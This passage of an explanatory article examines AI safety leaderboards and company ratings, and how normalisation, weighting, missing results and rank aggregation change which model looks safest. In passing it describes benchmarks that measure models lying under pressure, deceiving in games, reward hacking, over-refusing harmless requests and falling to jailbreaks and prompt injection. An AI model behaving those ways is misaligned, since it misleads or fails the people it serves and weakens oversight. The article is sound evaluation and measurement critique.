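# Safety leaderboards and third-party ratings of AI models: how method, weighting and dates shape the comparison

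## What safety leaderboards and ratings rate

A *safety leaderboard* is a published table that ranks AI models by one or more safety scores. A *third-party rating* is a safety score or grade that an outside organization gives to a model or the company that built it. Universities, nonprofits and security firms publish both.

A safety score may apply to a model, a product or a company, although headline writers use "AI safety" for all three. A model is the trained network that takes in text and returns text. A product is the model plus the filters, standing instructions and account checks that its seller puts around it. A company's score covers its policies, testing habits and record.

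### Models on test items

Model leaderboards rank models by their scores on *benchmarks*, which are fixed sets of test items with a rule for scoring a model's answers or actions. Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models publishes two relevant ones, HELM Safety and AIR-Bench 2024. HELM Safety combines five tests covering violence, fraud, discrimination, sexual content, harassment and deception, and scores each model from 0 to 1, where higher is safer. AIR-Bench 2024 has 5,694 prompts in 314 risk categories based on government regulations and company policies. A model's score is the share of these prompts it properly refuses.

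The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reprints both sets of scores as they stood on May 31, 2026. Among the eight models with results, Alibaba's Qwen3.6-max-preview leads HELM Safety with 0.98, and GLM 5.1, from the Chinese company Z.ai, leads AIR-Bench with 0.94.

A model that refused every request would get a perfect score on AIR-Bench, so HELM Safety also includes XSTest, which tests for *over-refusal*, or declining harmless requests such as how to kill a frozen computer process. GLM 5.1 has the lowest XSTest score of the eight models, 0.46. This suggests that it refuses too much, but over-refusal can't fully explain its results, because it also scores lowest on SimpleSafetyTests, a set of plainly harmful requests. It scores 0.81 there, while every other model scores at least 0.91.

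The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, runs its own tests and publishes a Risk Index from 0 to 100, where lower scores are safer. According to its *AI Safety Newsletter #66*, the index averages six results: willingness to answer hazardous virology questions, vulnerability to attack when acting as an agent (a model that carries out tasks with tools), overconfidence on hard exam questions, lying under pressure, deception in text-based games, and wanton harm in text-based adventure games. Counting overconfidence about exam answers as "risk" raises a question of *construct validity*, the degree to which a test measures the property it is named after.

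### Products and their safeguards

A paid chatbot usually has safeguards beyond those in the model. Stephen Casper, a computer scientist and co-author of a Harvard study of AI-enabled terrorism, lists the layers in Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026): safety in the model itself, filters on the system, and monitoring of users. He thinks a developer who controls all access and uses every layer can make a model very secure against misuse, though not perfectly so.

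Two products can therefore share a model and differ considerably in safety, and a product can change overnight while its model stays the same. *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* (2026), from the security company F5's research arm, F5 Labs, lists a score as low as 17.94 for xAI's Grok-3 and a score of 89.61 for Grok 4.20, on an index where higher is better. F5's analysts could not tell whether xAI had permanently changed the model's behaviour or had only rewritten the system prompt, the standing instructions a provider places before the user's message.

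F5 publishes two such boards every month. CASI covers common jailbreaks (prompts written to get past a model's refusals) and prompt injections (hostile instructions hidden in material the model processes). ARS covers multi-step attacks on agents. In August 2026, Claude Fable 5 led CASI with a score of 98.01, and GPT-5.4 Mini led ARS with 92.33.

Gray Swan, a security start-up from Carnegie Mellon University, reports a separate rate for each test. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* has 17 benchmarks and 78 model reports, and the benchmarks measure different things. "Chemical Misuse Safeguards" measures how well protections hold under attack, while "Reward Hacking" measures how often an agent cheats at ordinary tasks with no attacker present.

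Boards like these usually report the *attack success rate*, the share of attempts to make a model misbehave that succeed. Gray Swan's latest public attack contest, which counts each user message as an attempt, recorded 157,308 successful attacks in 5.7 million attempts, or 2.8%, across 26 models. If each message had an independent 2.8% chance of success, an attacker with 15 messages would succeed at least once about 35% of the time ($1 - 0.972^{15}$). Both rates would be correct, but comparing a per-attempt rate on one board with a within-15-attempts rate on another would be misleading.

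Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run, are hard to fit into this part of the scheme because whoever deploys the model builds the product. In Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, the French developer Mistral complained that the Future of Life Institute's index penalises open models for this reason, saying that Mistral's customers add the controls their own setting requires. That seems a fair argument about product safeguards, but it does much less to excuse Mistral's 0.67 on HELM Safety, the lowest of the eight, because that score measures the model before customers add their controls. In iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, Gray Swan's co-founder Zico Kolter says that a firm hosting an open model itself wants to know that the model has reasonable alignment built in by default.

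### Companies and their practices

The AI Safety Index grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. The evidence comes from company documents, research papers, news reports, benchmark results and a survey that five of the companies returned. The *evidence cut-off*, the last day for including new information, was June 3, 2026. Seven outside experts then gave letter grades by domain, which the institute averaged into an overall score and letter. Anthropic came first with a C+ (2.66 out of 4.3) and Mistral last with an F (0.33).

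Much of this evidence concerns what companies disclose. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it cannot verify individual claims, must assume official reports are truthful, and has trouble distinguishing companies with poor practices from companies that disclose little.

Two smaller efforts assess some of the same things. SaferAI, a nonprofit, analyses and ranks companies' published safety frameworks, which set out which dangers would trigger which precautions. AI Lab Watch, a project by Zach Stein-Perlman last updated in September 2025, evaluates what leading developers do to avert catastrophic risks. The institute behind the larger index took its framework indicators and much of the underlying evidence from SaferAI, and part of its record of safety research from AI Lab Watch. It also uses model leaderboards in the company grade. Four of the nine indicators under "current harms"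 are benchmark suites, including HELM Safety and AIR-Bench. Some of the agreement among these sources therefore comes from shared evidence.

### When a company and its model part ways

Which of two AI developers is "safer" depends on whether the rating assesses the company or its model. For example, one company might have published danger thresholds, outside auditors and a working whistleblower channel, but a current model that fails against a common jailbreak. A rival might have none of those safeguards, but a model that consistently refuses harmful requests. The rival's model is safer to release to the public today, but the first company is more likely to find and admit its model's flaw, and to hold back a worse model next year.

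Real companies come close to this.

| Company and model | Company score (higher is better) | HELM Safety (higher is better) | Center for AI Safety Risk Index (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.01 (C) | 0.87 | 57.70 |
| Alibaba Cloud, Qwen3.6-max-preview | 0.87 (D-) | 0.98 | 56.32 |
| xAI, Grok 4.3 | 0.65 (F) | 0.87 | 47.10 |

Alibaba has the top model on HELM Safety but gets a D- as a company, with an F for risk assessment. Google DeepMind ranks third of nine companies, yet its model, Gemini, does worse on the Risk Index than Grok, the model from xAI, which fails overall as a company. Most of Grok's advantage comes from the virology questions, where it scores 43.9 and Gemini 99.5 (lower is better). Grok does worse than Gemini on attacks against agents. Alibaba's Qwen is also ahead of Gemini on the index, but that gap means little because Qwen has no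 result on one of the six tests, and a poor one would put it behind Gemini.

Grok also shows why the product needs its own line. The expert panel failed xAI on current harms, citing reports that people had used Grok to produce sexual abuse material and to "nudify" photographs, including photographs of minors. The benchmarks in the table test text and game-playing, so a model can score well on them even if people use the product in these ways.

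### Who does the rating

Stanford's benchmarks come from a university, and the Center for AI Safety, SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute are nonprofits, which can also have a point of view. Axios notes that the Future of Life Institute has long pressed for aggressive action on catastrophic AI risk, and that several members of its panel, including Stuart Russell of Berkeley, share that concern. Such a panel would probably grade hard, but it is less clear that this changes the order of the companies. On existential safety, where those views should matter most, Anthropic and OpenAI have a D+, Google DeepMind a D and the other six companies an F. The same three companies have the highest overall grades.

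Security vendors have a commercial interest in the results because they sell remedies for the weaknesses they measure. F5 runs its leaderboards with its own commercial attack-testing product. Gray Swan ranks models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, and named all three companies as users of its services when it announced a $40 million funding round (Gray Swan, 2026). Forbes' *Vojska od 15.000 hakera ovog AI startupa testira Claude, GPT-5 i Gemini* describes the firm's software for attacking models and for blocking harmful outputs, and reports that Kolter also sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation.

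OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra has the lowest cheating rate on Gray Swan's reward-hacking test, 0.8%, but this doesn't prove that Gray Swan favours OpenAI. Nvidia helped develop 12 of Gray Swan's new benchmarks, yet iAfrica reports that an Nvidia model was the most vulnerable to prompt injection, compromised 94.3% of the time within 15 attacks. Gray Swan says it pays for its public evaluations itself and controls the findings. I think bias is more likely in its choice of what to test, because a firm that sells protection against attacks will tend to measure attacks.

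### From one prompt to a headline

HarmBench, the jailbreak test within HELM Safety, contains items such as a request for a fraudulent email, worded to get past the model's refusals. Someone has to decide to include this kind of request in the set and to leave out, for instance, requests for dubious medical advice.

The testers send the prompt to a *snapshot*, which is one fixed version of a model. A product name such as "Claude" may cover several snapshots. The testers choose the system prompt, the number of tries and whether any outside filters are running. The model answers, perhaps with a polite refusal followed by half of the email.

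HELM Safety uses *judge models*, language models that score another model's answers, to decide whether half an email counts as a failure. Its judges are OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. How borderline cases are scored depends on the judge and its instructions. GPT-4o helps score GPT-5.5, another OpenAI model, which is a reason to have people check the scores, though it isn't evidence of bias. The discrimination test, BBQ, doesn't need a judge model because a program only has to match each answer against a key.

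The benchmark score is the average of the judgements, which is 0.99 on HarmBench for both GPT-5.5 and Qwen. An *aggregate score* combines the results of several benchmarks into one number. If the tests use different units, or if higher scores are better on some and worse on others, the publisher must first put them on a common scale, which is called *normalisation*. Each test has a *nominal weight*, its stated share of the aggregate, and an *effective weight*, how much it affects the final ranking given the spread of its scores and its overlap with the other tests. Across the eight models, scores run from 0.47 to 0.99 on HarmBench but only from 0.89 to 0.99 on AnthropicRedTeam, so HarmBench affects the ranking far more when the two have equal nominal weights.

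Leaderboard compilers also have to decide how to handle odd results. Gemini 3.1 Pro has a score of 0.00 on BBQ. Including it would give the model a five-test average of 0.70, but the published average is 0.87, the mean of the other four tests.

Qwen's five scores average 0.978, GPT-5.5's 0.974 and Claude Opus 4.7's 0.962. Ranking the models first, second and third hides the fact that the top two differ by 0.004. The publisher also chose which models to include, and this table omits Meta's Muse Spark. A letter rating adds a *grade boundary*, the score that separates one letter grade from the next.

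Finally, a claim that a model or company is the "safest" may rest on a single average or grade. The Center for AI Safety called Claude Opus 4.5 "the safest frontier model" based on an average of 33.6 over six tests. *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* (Krishan, 2026) called Anthropic the safest AI company in the world based on a grade of C+.

### Measuring agreement between two orders

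To say how far two leaderboards agree, one needs a *rank correlation*, a measure of how far orderings match. For two orderings the usual choice is Kendall's tau. Go through every pair of models and count the pairs that both boards put in the same order ($C$) and the pairs that they put in opposite orders ($D$). With $n$ models and no ties,

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{n(n-1)/2}.$$

Kendall's tau is 1 when two boards rank models in the same order and −1 when the orders are exactly reversed. HELM Safety ranks GPT-5.5 first, Claude Opus 4.7 second and Grok 4.3 third, while the Risk Index puts Opus first, GPT-5.5 second and Grok third. The boards agree on two of the three pairs, so tau is (2 − 1)/3, or 0.33. If Qwen replaces Grok, HELM Safety's order is Qwen, GPT-5.5, Opus and the Risk Index's is the reverse, so tau falls to −1. Qwen lacks a result on one Risk Index test, but even a perfect result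 there would leave it third. Such a large change from replacing one model is a good reason to distrust a tau computed from a handful of models.

Kendall's W does the same job for three or more orderings. It runs from 0, no agreement, to 1, identical orders, and it has no negative values because three boards cannot all be opposites of one another. To compute it, add up each model's ranks across the $m$ boards, take the squared distance of each total from the average total, and sum these to get $S$. Then

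$$W = \frac{12S}{m^2(n^3 - n)}.$$

TrustLLM, a trustworthiness benchmark from 45 research institutions, ranks Opus first, GPT-5.5 second and Grok third. Adding these ranks to those from HELM Safety and the Risk Index gives totals of 4, 5 and 9, with an average of 6, so $S$ is 14 and W is 0.78. Three boards that ordered the models at random would average a W of 0.33, so a W of 0 means less agreement than chance produces on average.

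## Combining unlike tests into one score

To combine several test results into one score, a publisher has to decide which direction counts as better on each test, how to put the tests on a common scale, how to handle missing results, and how to combine the rest. The Risk Index from the Center for AI Safety is a convenient example because the Future of Life Institute reprints its component results as of May 15, 2026, so anyone can redo the arithmetic. A lower result is safer on every test in the index.

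| Model | Attacks on agents | Virology | Over-confidence | Lying (MASK) | Deception (Machiavelli) | Wanton harm (TextQuests) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 44.5 | 42.3 | 28.1 | 17.1 | 56.0 | 20.8 | 34.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 41.5 | 84.0 | 41.9 | 9.9 | 52.0 | 24.4 | 42.3 |
| Grok 4.3 | 90.1 | 43.9 | 42.5 | 48.3 | 53.7 | 3.9 | 47.1 |
| GLM 5.1 | 75.8 | 98.4 | 58.5 | 15.8 | 56.6 | 22.0 | 54.5 |
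| Qwen3.6-max-preview | N/A | 99.5 | 66.3 | 38.5 | 60.1 | 17.2 | 56.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 68.0 | 99.5 | 50.3 | 53.8 | 55.7 | 18.8 | 57.7 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 90.9 | 100.0 | 57.1 | 32.6 | 54.6 | 26.2 | 60.2 |
| Mistral Large | 90.9 | 100.0 | 80.5 | 58.6 | 66.1 | 19.5 | 69.3 |

The index is a plain average. If $x_{ij}$ is model $i$'s result on test $j$, and there are $k$ tests, the model's score is

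$$A_i = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} x_{ij}.$$

Opus's six results add up to 208.8, for an average of 34.8, and GPT-5.5's add up to 253.7, for an average of 42.3. The other published averages are also correct, based on the available results.

Opus's lead over GPT-5.5 comes mostly from the virology questions, which account for 41.7 of the 44.9 points between their totals. The two models win three tests each, and without virology Opus would average 33.3 and GPT-5.5 33.9, close to a tie. Someone who worries mainly about biological weapons may think virology should decide the ranking, but readers can't tell from the average alone that it did.

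### Which direction is better

Before averaging tests, a publisher has to make sure that higher scores are better on all of them or worse on all of them. On a scale from 0 to 100, it can reverse a test by replacing each score $x$ with $100 - x$. GovTech, Singapore's government technology agency, does something similar in its *Responsible AI Bench*, which measures how unequally a model treats different groups and then inverts the result on its chart so that fairer models appear further to the right.

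The virology column shows how a compiler could misread whether a high score is good or bad. The Future of Life Institute describes the score as the rate at which models refuse hazardous virology questions, which would make a high number good. The Center for AI Safety, which runs the test, says it measures how useful a model is in answering such questions, so a high number is bad. The center's description is almost certainly right, because lower is safer in the rest of the index. A compiler who relied on the institute's description and reversed the column would put GPT-5.5 first with 31.0 and Opus third with 37.4, while Grok would fall from third to seventh.

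Refusal is especially hard to score because it is good for some prompts and bad for others. Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) argue in *RefusalBench* that ranking models by how often they refuse biology research prompts puts them in the wrong order. On the RefusalBench leaderboard, Grok 4.20 refuses 46% of all prompts and Gemini 3.1 Pro refuses 8%, but they refuse similar shares of benign prompts (3% for Grok and 4% for Gemini). A reader who saw only the overall rates could think Grok was either much safer or much less useful, depending on the reader's concerns.

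The board's headline measure, Youden's J, deals with this by subtracting one rate from another:

$$J = \text{share of dangerous prompts refused} - \text{share of benign prompts refused}.$$

A model that refuses everything gets a J of $1 - 1 = 0$, as does a model that answers everything. Grok's J is 0.97 and Gemini's is 0.92. Most of the difference in their overall refusal rates comes from borderline prompts and from "dual-use" prompts, which could serve research or harm. Grok refuses 82% of the dual-use prompts and Gemini refuses 17%. The board scores more refusal as better on these prompts, but a biologist with a legitimate project could reasonably disagree.

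HELM Safety includes both HarmBench and XSTest. Stanford AIMS's *HarmBench* page describes 400 harmful requests, which a model should refuse. Its *XSTest* page describes 450 prompts that mix harmless questions with unsafe lookalikes, so a model loses points for refusing the harmless ones as well as for answering the unsafe ones. Averaging the two scores is sensible as long as nobody reads the result as a refusal rate, since refusing raises the HarmBench score but can lower the XSTest score.

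### A common scale

The simplest method is to average the results without normalising them. HELM Safety and the Risk Index both do this, because HELM Safety's tests all run from 0 to 1 and the Risk Index's all run from 0 to 100.

Scores on the same range can mean different things on different tests. HELM Safety's discrimination test is multiple choice, and Stanford AIMS's *BBQ* page shows that each answer scores either 0 or 1, so a score of 0.90 means that one answer in ten was wrong. Stanford AIMS's *Anthropic Red Team* and *SimpleSafetyTests* pages describe intermediate ratings from the judge models. On those tests, 0.90 could mean that one reply in ten was as bad as possible or that every reply was slightly flawed, a difference that would matter to a developer deciding whether to release the model.

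Even two results reported under the same test name may not be comparable. According to Stanford AIMS, HELM's version of HarmBench gives the model each harmful request directly, while the original evaluation applies 16 attack methods to the requests and uses a different classifier to judge the replies. A developer's own HarmBench score might therefore be lower than HELM's for the same model, even if both are correct.

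Test length also affects how much each answer counts. HELM's run has 999 BBQ questions but only 100 items in SimpleSafetyTests. Because the five tests count equally, one reply on SimpleSafetyTests moves a model's average about ten times as much as one answer on BBQ. Pooling all 2,944 items would make BBQ about a third of the total. GLM 5.1, which has a perfect BBQ score, trails Grok 4.3 by 0.81 to 0.87 in the published table but would lead by 0.88 to 0.82 if the items were pooled.

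Some publishers rescale each test by the results that models actually get. *Min-max* normalisation sets the lowest result to 0 and the highest to 1:

$$z_{ij} = \frac{x_{ij} - \min_j}{\max_j - \min_j}.$$

All the Benchmarks, a leaderboard of model capabilities, rescales scores with this formula and then averages them. Its stated aim is for benchmarks with different scales to contribute equally. It takes the minimum and maximum across all the models on its list, which has the drawback that a new model can change the scores of all the others.

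The next table shows this with two columns from the Risk Index, rescaled first for GLM, Gemini and DeepSeek alone, then again with Grok added. Lower scores are still safer.

| Model | Lying (MASK) | Wanton harm (TextQuests) | Min-max average without Grok | Min-max average with Grok |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.1 | 15.8 | 22.0 | 0.22 | 0.41 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 53.8 | 18.8 | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 32.6 | 26.2 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
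| Grok 4.3 | 48.3 | 3.9 | – | 0.43 |

Adding Grok to the comparison moves DeepSeek ahead of Gemini, although neither model has a new result. Grok's 3.9 on TextQuests, where lower is better, widens the range of results from 18.8–26.2 to 3.9–26.2. On a scale from 0 (best) to 1 (worst), Gemini's 18.8 therefore goes from 0 to 0.67, while DeepSeek's 26.2 stays at 1. This shrinks Gemini's lead on TextQuests from 1.00 to 0.33, less than DeepSeek's unchanged lead of 0.56 on MASK.

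A *z-score* measures how many standard deviations a result lies from the average of all models:

$$z_{ij} = \frac{x_{ij} - \bar{x}_j}{s_j},$$

where $\bar{x}_j$ is the mean result on test $j$ and $s_j$ is the standard deviation. One extreme result usually distorts z-scores less than min-max scores, because every model contributes to $s_j$. But a new model still changes both the mean and the standard deviation, and in this example z-scores give the same reversal. Gemini goes from 0.05 to 0.61, and DeepSeek from 0.59 to 0.33.

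A publisher can avoid the problem by fixing the end points in advance, either at the limits of the scale or at the results of a named set of older models. Old scores then don't change when new models are added. For the complete Risk Index, the choice of end points currently makes little difference. Min-max scaling across all eight models changes the order only by moving Gemini above Qwen, and Qwen's score has a bigger problem than scaling.

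### Missing results

Qwen has no result for attacks on agents. Its published score of 56.32 is the average of the other five tests, which is the same as assuming it would score 56.32 on the sixth. This is generous, because the other seven models average 71.7 on that test.

There are several other ways to deal with the gap.

| Treatment of the missing result | Qwen's average | Qwen's place out of eight |
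|---|---|---|
| Average the five available results, as published | 56.3 | 5th |
| Fill the gap with the best result of the other models (41.5) | 53.9 | 4th |
| Fill the gap with their mean (71.7) | 58.9 | 6th |
| Fill the gap with their worst result (90.9) | 62.1 | 7th |
| Drop the test for every model | 56.3 | 7th |

Qwen would rank between fourth and seventh with any result within the range of the other models' results. It would need a result below 45.5 to come fourth, and only Opus and GPT-5.5 have results that low.

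The last row is the only one that compares all eight models on the same tests without inventing a result, and Qwen fares badly in it. Grok rises to second with 38.5, ahead of GPT-5.5 with 42.4, because its 90.1 on attacks no longer counts. Dropping a test because one model has no result for it can therefore change the order of two others. It also removes the index's only test of resistance to attack.

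The more cautious option is to leave Qwen out of the ranking or to print a range such as "4th to 7th". Readers may forget about a model that is left out, as they might with Meta's Muse Spark, which has no result on any of the benchmark suites in the institute's tables. But if a ranking averages whatever results exist, a developer that could decline individual tests would do best to decline the one on which it expects to do worst. Nothing suggests that Alibaba did this with Qwen.

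### A zero that may not be a result

HELM Safety has a similar problem, because Gemini 3.1 Pro's published average leaves out its score of 0.00 on BBQ. That average ties Gemini with Grok at two decimal places, just behind the top three, but including the zero would drop it to seventh, ahead of only Mistral. If BBQ is dropped for every model, Gemini comes sixth. The table has no note about the omission, so a reader can't tell whether Stanford or the Future of Life Institute made it.

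Leaving out the zero was probably right, because it is hard to score that low on BBQ through prejudice alone. The test asks about people from different social groups, first with too little information to answer and then with enough. Each question offers three answers, so random guessing would get about 333 of HELM's 999 questions right. A score that rounds to 0.00 means at most four correct answers, and a model would have to know most of the right answers to avoid them that often.

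A format failure is a much more likely explanation. If the model answers in a form the scoring program can't read, or the provider's filter returns an empty reply, the model scores zero however fair it is. Earlier results are strong circumstantial evidence for this explanation, though only Gemini's raw replies could show for certain whether it is right. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Stanfords HELM Safety Benchmark* (2025), which shows the leaderboard as of November 2025, lists BBQ scores between 0.93 and 0.99 for all six models with results, including 0.96 for the older Gemini 2.5 Pro.

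The same reasoning casts doubt on a score that was included in the average. Mistral scored 0.14 on BBQ, also far below what guessing would produce. On the other four tests, Mistral's average rises from 0.67 to about 0.80, and it passes GLM, which falls to last place. Mistral's safety results on this board are therefore probably better than the published average suggests. They still aren't good, because Mistral also has the lowest HarmBench score, 0.47, which a problem with multiple-choice answers would not explain.

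DeepSeek and xAI also have suspicious drops. DeepSeek's R1 scored 0.97 on BBQ in the 2025 table and its V4 Pro scores 0.49, while Grok went from 0.94 to 0.63. A change in how the models reply, or in how the test reads their replies, seems more plausible than four developers all releasing more biased models within a few months. If so, it is hard to defend omitting one score and including the other three.

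Stanford CRFM's *HELM Safety* (2024), the post that launched the board, lists two measures for BBQ, accuracy and a separate bias score, but only accuracy goes into the average. Two models that each get 5% of the questions wrong therefore receive the same credit, even if one makes scattered mistakes and the other always errs against the same group.

### An average outside the range of its parts

Readers can check a published average without knowing its weights. If the weights $w_j$ are not negative and add up to 1, then

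$$\min_j x_{ij} \;\le\; \sum_j w_j x_{ij} \;\le\; \max_j x_{ij}.$$

In words, no weighted mean can be lower than its lowest part or higher than its highest.

Gemini's published average on AIR-Bench is 0.77, which is lower than its score in any of the benchmark's four risk groups. It scores 0.81 on system and operational risks, 0.83 on content safety, 0.82 on societal risks and 0.85 on legal and rights-related risks. Rounding can't explain the gap of 0.04 between the average and the lowest group score.

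Two of the other columns also differ from a simple mean of the four groups. The mean is 0.33 for Mistral and 0.79 for Grok, but the table lists 0.40 and 0.77. The remaining five models match a simple mean to within rounding. Unequal weights don't explain the differences, because no single set of weights produces the published averages for all three of Opus, GPT-5.5 and Mistral, even with a full allowance for rounding. A simple mean does reproduce all eight averages in the previous edition, Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Stanfords HELM AIR Benchmark* (2025).

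One possible cause is a copying error. Gemini's 0.77 is also Grok's average, in the next column with results, and Mistral's 0.40 is also its score for legal and rights-related risks. Copying from the wrong cell would produce these matches, but it wouldn't explain Grok's figure, and two-digit numbers often match by chance.

The other possibility is that the "average" is calculated differently from the four group scores. Suppose a group has two categories of prompt, and the model refuses 70% of the 90 prompts in one and all 10 prompts in the other. The mean of the two category scores is 0.85, but the share of all prompts refused is 0.73. If every group looks like this, and the publisher computes the group scores by category and the overall score by prompt, the overall score falls below all four group scores without any arithmetic error. AIR-Bench has several layers of categories, so something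 like this could happen. A file index from 2024 on the Stanford NLP server lists separate score tables for the benchmark's top level and three finer levels, but it doesn't show which of them the institute used.

On this evidence, either explanation or both could be right. It is safest to use the four group scores and ignore the average. If the group scores are right, a simple mean of them puts Gemini fifth with 0.83, ahead of Grok and DeepSeek, instead of tied for sixth.

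### Means and ranks

The arithmetic mean is only one way to combine results. A *geometric mean* multiplies the $k$ results and takes the $k$th root:

$$G_i = \left(\prod_{j=1}^{k} x_{ij}\right)^{1/k}.$$

A *mean rank* is the average of a model's ranks on each test, so it ignores the size of the results. *Worst-case scoring* uses only a model's worst result.

The next table applies each rule to the seven models with complete results on the Risk Index. The geometric mean uses $100 - x$ in place of each test score $x$, so higher is safer in that column. Lower is safer in the others.

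| Model | Arithmetic mean | Mean rank | Geometric mean, reversed scale | Worst result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 34.8 | 2.67 | 63.7 | 56.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 42.3 | 2.33 | 51.1 | 84.0 |
| Grok 4.3 | 47.1 | 3.00 | 44.1 | 90.1 |
| GLM 5.1 | 54.5 | 4.50 | 27.8 | 98.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57.7 | 4.00 | 22.6 | 99.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 60.2 | 5.25 | 0.0 | 100.0 |
| Mistral Large | 69.3 | 6.25 | 0.0 | 100.0 |

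Opus is first by every rule except mean rank, which puts GPT-5.5 ahead of it. Opus leads GPT-5.5 by 41.7 points on virology, but this counts as only two places because Grok is the only model between them. On Machiavelli, GPT-5.5 leads by 4 points, which counts as four places because three other models lie in between. Mean rank is useful when the scales are so different that the size of a gap means nothing, but here it gives the 4-point gap twice the weight of the 41.7-point gap.

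A result near zero pulls the geometric mean down sharply, so the method makes sense only if zero is bad. DeepSeek and Mistral have the worst possible virology result, 100, which becomes 0 on the reversed scale and makes their combined score 0 regardless of their other results. On the original scale, where lower is better, the geometric mean instead rewards an extremely good result. Grok's 3.9 on TextQuests would then place it above GPT-5.5, with 34.5 against 35.0. The arithmetic mean avoids this problem because reversing every test only reverses the order of the scores.

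### What Arrow's theorem implies

Combining ranks has a deeper difficulty, and three columns of the Risk Index happen to illustrate it.

| Test | Safest | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying (MASK) | GLM | DeepSeek | Gemini |
| Wanton harm (TextQuests) | Gemini | GLM | DeepSeek |
| Deception (Machiavelli) | DeepSeek | Gemini | GLM |

GLM beats DeepSeek on two of the three tests, DeepSeek beats Gemini on two, and Gemini beats GLM on two. Each model therefore beats one of the others on a majority of tests and loses to the other, so none of the three is the safest. The Marquis de Condorcet described the same paradox for voters in the eighteenth century.

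In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no cleverer rule can remove the difficulty altogether. Treat the tests as voters and the models as candidates. There are at least three models, each test provides only an order, and the rule has to produce a consistent overall order whatever the tests' orders turn out to be. One would like the rule to meet these conditions:

- If every test places model A above model B, the overall order does too.
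- The overall order of A and B depends only on how the tests order A and B, and not on where they place some other model.
- No single test dictates the overall order regardless of the rest.

By Arrow's theorem, no rule can meet all of these conditions. Majority voting between pairs fails because it can rank A above B, B above C and C above A. Mean rank always gives an order, but it breaks the condition that the order of two models must not depend on which other models are included. In the table above, GPT-5.5 beats Opus by mean rank. If Gemini and DeepSeek are removed, GPT-5.5 and Opus tie, although neither one's scores have changed. GPT-5.5 led because Gemini and DeepSeek scored between it and Opus on Machiavelli.

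The theorem applies only to rules that use nothing but the order of the models on each test, so it doesn't make all aggregate scores arbitrary. A plain average of raw scores also uses the sizes of the gaps, so the theorem doesn't cover it. Opus has 34.8 and GPT-5.5 has 42.3 whichever other models are in the table. But the publisher must treat a point on virology as equal to a point on Machiavelli, which is a judgement about harm that can't be made from statistics alone. Min-max scores and z-scores also use the sizes of the gaps, but they depend on the other models through the minimum, the maximum or the mean, which is why Grok's presence could reverse the order of Gemini and DeepSeek.

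Guanhua Zhang and Moritz Hardt apply this analogy to real benchmarks in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* (2024). They find that the more a benchmark's tests disagree about the order of models, the more easily irrelevant changes alter the overall ranking, whether the benchmark averages scores or combines ranks. This is uncomfortable for safety boards, which mix tests of virology, lying and behaviour in text adventures precisely because they measure different things. A board could become more stable by using only tests that rank models in the same order, but all except one of those tests would be redundant.

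### The case for and against averaging

One advantage of averaging is that every test affects the result, so a developer can't get a good score by fixing one weakness and ignoring the others. Random errors on different tests also tend to cancel, and one broken test has a limited effect. If Gemini's zero on BBQ is a format failure, counting it lowers the model's average by 0.17, whereas worst-case scoring would give Gemini 0.00 for all of HELM Safety.

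The main objection is *compensation*, where a good result on one test makes up for a bad result on another. Grok comes third on the Risk Index despite scoring 90.1 for attacks on agents, almost the worst result in the table. Its 3.9 on TextQuests helps to offset this. With equal weights, each point a model gains by behaving well in text adventures cancels a point it loses by giving in to attackers. Few people would knowingly accept that exchange, since an agent's good behavior in a game does not protect a company that lets it read email.

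Letting a high score on one test offset a low score on another is easier to defend when the tests measure roughly the same property, as several exams in one subject do, than when they measure separate dangers. Changing the weights changes how much one score can offset another, but doesn't prevent it unless a weight is zero.

Worst-case scoring does stop it, and it suits deliberate misuse well. An attacker chooses where to attack, so a model's strongest defences don't matter much if there is a weak one. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, takes a similar approach, ranking the safeguards of four models by the estimated cost to an attacker of defeating them. In ordinary use, nobody is looking for the weakest point, and the expected harm from accidents depends on how often each kind of failure occurs and how bad it is. That calls for an average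 weighted by frequency and severity, which none of these boards uses.

Worst-case scoring also depends more than averaging does on how each test is scaled. Opus's worst result is 56.0 on Machiavelli, where all eight models score between 52.0 and 66.1. Its 44.5 for attacks on agents counts as a better result, but may well be the more serious weakness. Five of the eight models score at least 98.4 on virology, so worst-case scoring separates them by tiny differences on that one test and ignores all their other results.

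A publisher could instead report the most important results separately from the average. Princeton HAL's *Provider* page for Google's models, which reports how reliably they work as agents, appears to do this. Its reliability score matches the mean of consistency, predictability and robustness to within rounding, and safety has a separate column. Gemini 2.5 Pro's safety score of 0.89 on one airline customer-service test therefore does not affect its reliability score of 0.74. The reader has to look at two numbers, which seems a minor drawback.

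Another option is to set a minimum standard on each serious danger and average only the models that meet it. Suppose a buyer requires a score below 50 on both virology and attacks on agents. Of the seven models with complete results, only Opus passes. GPT-5.5 fails on virology, and Grok fails on attacks. Qwen's missing result doesn't matter, because its 99.5 on virology already rules it out. If the buyer lowers the limit to 40, no model passes, though an average would still rank one of them first.

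## Weights, stated and real

Every average assigns weights to its tests, and a plain average weights them equally. But a test's nominal weight (its stated share of the score) can be very different from its effective weight (how much it affects the final ranking).

### What equal weights do

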